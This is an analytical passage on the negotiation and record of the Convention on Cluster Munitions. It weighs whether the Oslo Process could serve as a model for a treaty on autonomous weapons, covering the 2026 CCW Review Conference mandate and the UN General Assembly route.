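O'Ceallaigh issued a complete text on Wednesday morning and asked delegations whether their capitals could accept it. He had decided to allow no further changes, in case the whole agreement collapsed. The coalition asked him for a change to Article 21 and brought Britain and Canada into the discussion, but Canada refused. Then Lebanon said it would not accept the treaty unless Article 4 "strongly" encouraged past users of cluster munitions to help clear them. Britain had opposed the word. O'Ceallaigh asked the British to accept it, and London agreed within two minutes.

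O'Ceallaigh still did not know whether the African states would accept an exemption they had opposed throughout. He called first on Zambia's deputy foreign minister, Fashion Phiri, who was friendly but did not endorse the text. O'Ceallaigh described it as a package in which every side had made concessions. Zambia then spoke again, for the Africa Group, and accepted the package but warned that the group would reconsider if anyone reopened it. New Zealand, Canada, Mexico and others also supported it. With that support, O'Ceallaigh added the word "strongly" as a "correction", and nobody objected.

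All 107 participating states formally adopted the convention on 30 May without a vote. They never used the two-thirds rule, but it probably affected how they bargained, since a government that held out could lose influence over the text.

Ninety-four states signed the treaty in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008, including 12 of the 14 like-minded states. Of the other two, Slovakia joined in 2015, but Finland still has not. The thirtieth ratification, in February 2010, brought the treaty into force on 1 August that year.

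### The missing powers

Besides his objection about warships, Mull argued more broadly that no agreement could deal with the weapon's humanitarian impact unless all the major producers and users helped to write it. Bent Wigotski, the Danish ambassador who chaired the CCW talks, said that countries holding more than 90 per cent of the world's stocks had stayed out of the Oslo Process and did not intend to join the treaty.

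Borrie replied that the process existed because those producers and users had failed to agree in the CCW, partly because it operated by consensus. He also reported hopes that the ban would stigmatize the weapon among non-members, some of which might later change their minds. He cited the example of Brazil, which was reviewing its policy with a view to joining.

CCW talks continued after Dublin, and by 2011 members had a draft protocol that would have banned certain cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States wanted the protocol, and supporters argued that a partial ban was better than nothing for states that would not join the Oslo treaty. The advocacy group Article 36 answered that the draft was weaker than American national policy, and that China and Russia had not revealed what it would oblige them to do. The draft would also have given new legal cover to later cluster munitions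 that the Oslo treaty banned. At the Fourth Review Conference that November, about 50 states, many of them members of the Oslo treaty, declared that there was no consensus, and the conference did not adopt the draft.

This time, the treaty's supporters had themselves used the consensus practice to block a text. They may have given up some uncertain limits on the largest arsenals. The CCW, the forum Mull preferred, has produced no restriction on cluster munitions, so he was comparing the Oslo treaty with an agreement that states never reached.

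### What the members did

The convention now has 112 parties. Another 12 states have signed but not ratified, according to the coalition's summary of Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 (Mines Action Canada, 2026). About one state a year has joined lately, and the newest members are Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu.

*Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), Handicap International's German summary of the survey, records that 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions with 179 million submunitions. Peru destroyed the last of these stocks in December 2023. By comparison, the United States alone held more than 700 million submunitions in 2008. Six members keep a few live munitions for training and research, as the treaty permits.

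The survey has found no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state after it joined the treaty, apart from transfers that the treaty allows. Its compilers campaign for the ban and have good reason to publicize violations, so this is fairly good evidence of compliance. Transit may be the weak point. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, including some from Bulgaria, which is a member of the treaty.

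Some of the destruction would have happened even without the treaty. In 2007 an internal French review found that most of France's cluster munitions were of limited use. On 23 May 2008, before the final text existed, France withdrew the M26 rocket, which made up more than 90 per cent of its stock. Britain had already given up two older types. But weapons withdrawn from service are not always destroyed. Armies can keep old ammunition for decades, and the American shells later sent to Ukraine came from such stocks.

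The treaty made more difference to weapons that governments wanted to keep. Britain defended the M85 and M73 almost to the end of the negotiations. In the second week at Dublin, Spain tried to save submunitions with electronic fuzes, but it failed and had to give up its own MAT-120 mortar round. These governments are unlikely to have scrapped modern weapons so soon without a treaty. But about 70 members never declared any stocks, and for most of them joining changed little militarily.

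Clearance has gone more slowly. The survey counts 11 members that have finished, while a paper for the 2026 Review Conference, posted on the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) website, counts 18. Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only member to have finished since 2021, and members have asked for 22 deadline extensions. Clearance also began before the treaty. The Lao clearance agency dates from 1996, and much of the money has come from the United States, which is not a member. When the United States froze foreign aid in February 2025, clearance suffered in several regions.

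### Use and production outside the treaty

Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 President Joe Biden agreed to send Ukraine American artillery shells filled with submunitions because Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells. He did so despite the weapon's stigma, which made the transfer awkward, and overrode a congressional restriction on exporting cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Britain, Canada and other treaty members restated their opposition to the weapon but continued to work with the American and Ukrainian governments, as Article 21 allows.

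Lithuania then became the first country to leave the treaty. Its government argued that it could not renounce a weapon that Russia was using in a war nearby. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) records that the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Only one state has left in 15 years, but that state felt directly threatened, and the treaty depends on such states keeping their promise when doing so becomes difficult.

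Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members of the treaty, used cluster munitions in the period covered by the 2026 survey. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026. Cluster munitions were also used in Mali, which is a member, but investigators have not established who used them. Reports of use by Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States remain unconfirmed.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, reports that this was nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, ranks it as the third-highest total since the count began in 2010. The highest was 1,172, in 2022. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties in 2025. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar caused 946, and unexploded remnants caused the other 117.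 These are minimum figures because many cases go unrecorded.

Mull was therefore right that a treaty without the main users would leave much of the harm untouched. Borrie's hope that non-members would change their minds has mostly failed. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have still not joined. Neither has Brazil, one of 18 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, which looked like a success for the norm. But in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. That December, Russia and the United States cast the only votes against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. The United States had never voted against it before. Yet 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that had not joined the treaty.

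The members held their Third Review Conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions on the country between 1964 and 1973, and Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) puts the number left unexploded at 80 million. Before the opening, more than 270 delegates visited the village of Phikyai, where clearance teams have since 2016 released about 120 of the 347 hectares that surveyors found to be hazardous. The conference papers included draft wording on Lithuania's withdrawal and on the new transfers and use. The treaty now has a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) praises for its environmental commitments. Laos has a more immediate problem with funding, as its main long-term project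 to help victims closed after the American aid cuts.

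## Whether the model fits autonomous weapons

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons systems. CCW members have discussed these weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they decided to set up a group of government experts on the subject, which first met in 2017. By 2022 some campaigners had given up on the group and were looking to the Oslo Process as a model instead.

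### The case for copying Oslo

The fullest version of their argument is Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Its main author, Bonnie Docherty, compares the Oslo Process, the Ottawa Process and the negotiations for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and identifies four features that they shared and the CCW lacks. She repeated the argument in Just Security (2023) for the fifteenth anniversary of the Dublin agreement. Docherty also teaches at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which helped with the research for the report. Human Rights Watch helped found Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

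The Oslo and Ottawa Processes had a common purpose, because governments had to endorse the goal of a treaty before they could take full part in negotiating it. The CCW has no such requirement, and its members include both supporters of a treaty and states that want autonomous weapons. At the expert meeting of July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that these weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia also recommended them because they cannot panic. Docherty makes Oslo sound more united than it was, since Britain and Mexico endorsed the same declaration with very different bans in mind, but both had at least promised to conclude a treaty.

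The states in all three negotiations could also vote, whereas the CCW decides by consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the CCW experts' agenda because sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva, and the group lost two of its five days. The Oslo states never needed to vote, but Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made them more willing to compromise. The Netherlands voted against the final text of the nuclear ban treaty and could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

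The three negotiations also had deadlines. They took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption, while the CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for nine years without setting a date. In May 2023 the experts negotiated past midnight and agreed that states must not use such weapons if the weapons cannot comply with the laws of war. According to Docherty in Just Security, this means only that it is unlawful to use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully.

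The last feature is wide participation. Russia and India tried in July 2022 to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the experts' draft report, and in 2023 Russia had observers removed from informal sessions over the objections of 21 countries. But wide participation conflicts with the demand for a common purpose, because a pledge that states must endorse before they negotiate will keep out most of the treaty's opponents, including some of the leading developers of the weapons. Docherty accepts this, and thinks the absence of the major powers helped the other states write stronger rules.

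### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW made some progress after 2022. In 2023 its members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and from 2024 the group's Dutch chair collected these in a draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. By September 2026 more than 70 states took this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on a set of elements that month, after American and Russian delegates had cut or weakened many of its provisions.

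In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol. According to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), they proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end of that year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the diplomacy closely for his newsletter. Four of the seven states had belonged to the Oslo core group. The ambassador in charge of the mandate, Elmer Schialer, was from Peru, a fifth former member, and proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. As in 2006, the states most likely to negotiate outside the CCW first tried to negotiate within it.

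The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Blick's *L'ONU appelle à agir contre les robots tueurs* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the 128 members to open negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States. At the midpoint of the conference, the campaign counted 98 supporters among the states present, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures come from an interested party and may include governments that were merely open to a treaty, but nobody disputes that there was a large majority.

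Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It and the United States had earlier said that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. In Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the mandate shrank as follows:

- Schialer's proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- On Thursday evening its main provisions stood in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
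- On Friday afternoon the text was about a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". Then the presumption went too.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
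- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry argued that the result showed progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) notes that all the main military powers agreed to it. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty but could not get one by consensus, and said members would settle the instrument's legal form at the end. According to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un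 cadre sur les robots* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the talks would have to establish which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which weapons states may regulate instead.

The campaigners called the mandate watered down. The Red Cross also regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

The Swiss have a point, although they were also defending their own work. In 2021 the CCW's members asked their experts for "possible measures", in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and now for the instrument itself. They have also set a timetable, which removes one of Docherty's four complaints, at least on paper. But an instrument can be a voluntary code, and Russia or the United States can still block anything stronger. Russia has now refused the word "negotiate", but even when the members agreed in 2007 to "negotiate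 a proposal" on cluster munitions, they failed to produce a protocol.

### 2006 and 2026 compared

A treaty on autonomous weapons has far more supporters than one on cluster munitions had in 2006, when fewer than 30 of the CCW's 100 or so members backed a mandate. The campaign for it is also stronger. The Cluster Munition Coalition had one full-time employee in mid-2006, whereas Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by 2020. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials called for negotiations at a New York forum sponsored by six governments, the Red Cross and others, including the Future of Life Institute, which published *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

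But these states have mostly asked for a treaty inside the CCW, and how many would leave is unclear. In 2006 Norway announced its own conference before the Review Conference had closed. The published accounts of the 2026 conference mention no such offer. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere, but named no government willing to host them. Norway had called in October for a strong mandate from the CCW. Austria and Mexico are also candidates, since they and Norway hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014.

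The new mandate also makes it harder to leave the CCW. In 2006 the defeated sponsors got only another meeting of experts, so they had little to lose by leaving. A government that offered to host a conference now would have to explain why it could not wait until 2028. Some states had already told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that they feared seeming to undermine the CCW. Docherty answered that work could continue in both places, and that the CCW's 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which implies there could be others. The cluster munition talks support her, since most CCW members worked in both forums in 2008 and the United States accepted CCW negotiations only after the Oslo Process had begun.

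No use of autonomous weapons has yet had the effect that the use of cluster munitions in Lebanon had. Autonomous weapons have reportedly killed civilians in Ukraine, and campaigners cited the deaths in 2026. But responsibility for choosing a target is harder to document than the bomblets in the streets of Tibnin, which anyone could photograph and clearance teams could identify and count. A victim's wounds cannot show whether a person or a computer chose the target, and the wreckage of a drone may not show it either.

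The M85 study succeeded by checking governments' stated failure rate in the field. Governments that defend autonomous weapons say the weapons will spare civilians. To test that claim, an investigator would need to know how often the weapons attacked without human control and what a human operator would have done instead. The armed forces hold most of that information.

### What a treaty would ban

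The most basic objection to copying Oslo is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. An operator might steer a drone by remote control one day and let it choose its own targets the next. The same system can perform some tasks autonomously and leave others to its crew. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, already selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and some air-defence systems have done so for decades without artificial intelligence.

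In Dublin, MacKay could settle the definition of a cluster munition with limits on the number and weight of submunitions. Negotiators could not use such measurements to identify an autonomous weapon, which may look exactly like a remotely operated one. The core group's method of banning everything and leaving blanks for exceptions would be awkward too, because the ban would initially cover air-defence systems that many armies rely on. Members also could not declare and destroy their stocks in the same way if a software change can turn an ordinary weapon into a prohibited one.

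The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also less secure than the one against cluster munitions. Campaigners against cluster munitions could point to the wide area the weapons covered and the duds they left behind. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often argue that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but machines may get better at this. If they do, defenders of the weapons could argue for regulating them by performance, as Britain tried to do with the M85 submunition. The argument from human dignity avoids this problem because it holds that letting a machine decide to kill someone is wrong however accurate the machine is. But not every government accepts that premise, and no existing treaty states it.

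Supporters of a treaty have largely adapted to these difficulties. Under the approach Just Security describes, states would ban systems that operate without "meaningful human control" and require such control over all others. Commanders would have to be able to understand and predict what a system will do, and limit where and for how long it operates. Many campaigners and some governments would also ban systems that target people. Most of these rules concern how armies use a weapon, so negotiators would not need a complete list of autonomous weapons.

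That answers the objection about categories, but the states would still have to agree on what "meaningful" requires. Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can count shells in a depot, but would probably need to examine software, training and orders to judge whether a commander had enough control. The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers few lessons here because so much of it concerns destroying stocks and clearing land.

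The CCW has a precedent for banning a weapon before it comes into general use. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They did so by consensus, after the Red Cross had spent years consulting experts and the United States had dropped its opposition. So the CCW can ban a weapon when the major powers agree. But those lasers had a single, easily understood military effect, and the major powers had less to give up than they would with autonomous weapons.

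### The states that would stay out

Defenders of the CCW say that a treaty on a technology as advanced as autonomous weapons needs the states developing it. Human Rights Watch replies that more than half of the world's stockpilers of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the users and producers, took part in the Oslo Process. States that stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons could join later, and Docherty expects the stigma attached to the weapons to influence them until then.

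The evidence for that stigma has weakened since she wrote. In May 2023 she cited NATO states' refusal to send Ukraine cluster munitions, but two months later the United States agreed to send them. Members of the Oslo treaty still achieved a good deal in practice without the major powers, by destroying their own stocks, clearing their own land and helping their own survivors. A treaty on autonomous weapons would offer fewer of these benefits, since the weapons do not typically leave contaminated land behind. Its value would depend more on which states agreed to restrain themselves. This seems a stronger objection to the Oslo model than the problem of definition.

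Much would therefore depend on countries such as the like-minded states, most of which joined the Oslo treaty. When CCW members discussed autonomous weapons, some of these states disagreed with each other or were unwilling to accept binding rules. Seven European countries proposed prohibitions and regulations in July 2022, while Britain wanted a non-binding manual. Britain and Australia still preferred voluntary measures in 2023.

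European governments also have more reason to fear Russia than they had in 2008. Lithuania left the Oslo treaty because it would not renounce a weapon that Russia was using nearby, and governments could give the same reason for refusing to renounce autonomous weapons. Docherty, writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, answers that the weapons themselves threaten security because states may race to build them, armed groups may acquire them, and wars may start more easily or escalate faster. This is a good reason to want every state bound by a treaty, but it is less reassuring to a country that would be bound while its neighbour was not. A treaty that required human control would put such a country at less of a disadvantage than a total ban, because the country could keep many of its systems, but it might still have to accept slower reactions in battle.

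Joint operations would probably be harder to negotiate than they were in Dublin. If an ally builds autonomous functions into its air defences and many of its aircraft, an officer in a joint headquarters may not know when those functions are in use, and may depend on them for protection. The like-minded states would presumably demand another Article 21. The more common the allies' autonomous systems became, the more prohibited activity states parties would have to tolerate under such an article.

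### The General Assembly route

In theory, treaty supporters could stay in the CCW and change how it makes decisions. Its members decide by consensus in practice, but the convention does not require this, so they could vote instead. Russia and the United States would certainly object, and they might walk out if the majority overrode them. The supporters would then lose the participation of these states, which is the main advantage of staying.

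States could also avoid the consensus practice by negotiating through the UN General Assembly, as they did for the nuclear ban treaty. After members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final declaration in 2015, 138 states voted in the Assembly to set up a working group. In 2016 a resolution to convene a negotiating conference won 123 votes. The conference met for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. Its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and it adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention.

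Negotiating through the UN General Assembly does not depend on one government's willingness to invite and pay for everyone. It is open to UN members outside the CCW, and critics would find it harder to call the result illegitimate. Human Rights Watch considers the worry about legitimacy unfounded even for an independent process, since the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of the Oslo treaty and convenes its meetings. The Assembly's conference was worse than Oslo in one respect, because diplomats shut campaigners and the Red Cross out of the closed sessions that settled the text. The Assembly route also has no equivalent of the Wellington Declaration to keep opponents from taking full part, so they could slow the talks, though they could not veto the treaty.

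The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By October 2022 the treaty had 68 parties, none of them with nuclear weapons. A UN General Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise end up without any of the major developers as parties if they all refused to take part.

On 29 October 2026, in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution received 40 more votes in favour than the one that convened the nuclear conference in 2016. As quoted in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), however, it calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Some governments may have voted for it because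 it left the matter with the CCW.

The vote was therefore not a mandate to negotiate outside the CCW, and fewer states support doing so than the vote suggests. But a resolution to convene a conference would not need all 163 states. Its sponsors could also point out that the CCW declined even to use the word "negotiate" three weeks after receiving the First Committee's request. The First Committee meets every October, so they could next submit such a resolution in 2027, about halfway through the CCW's new mandate.
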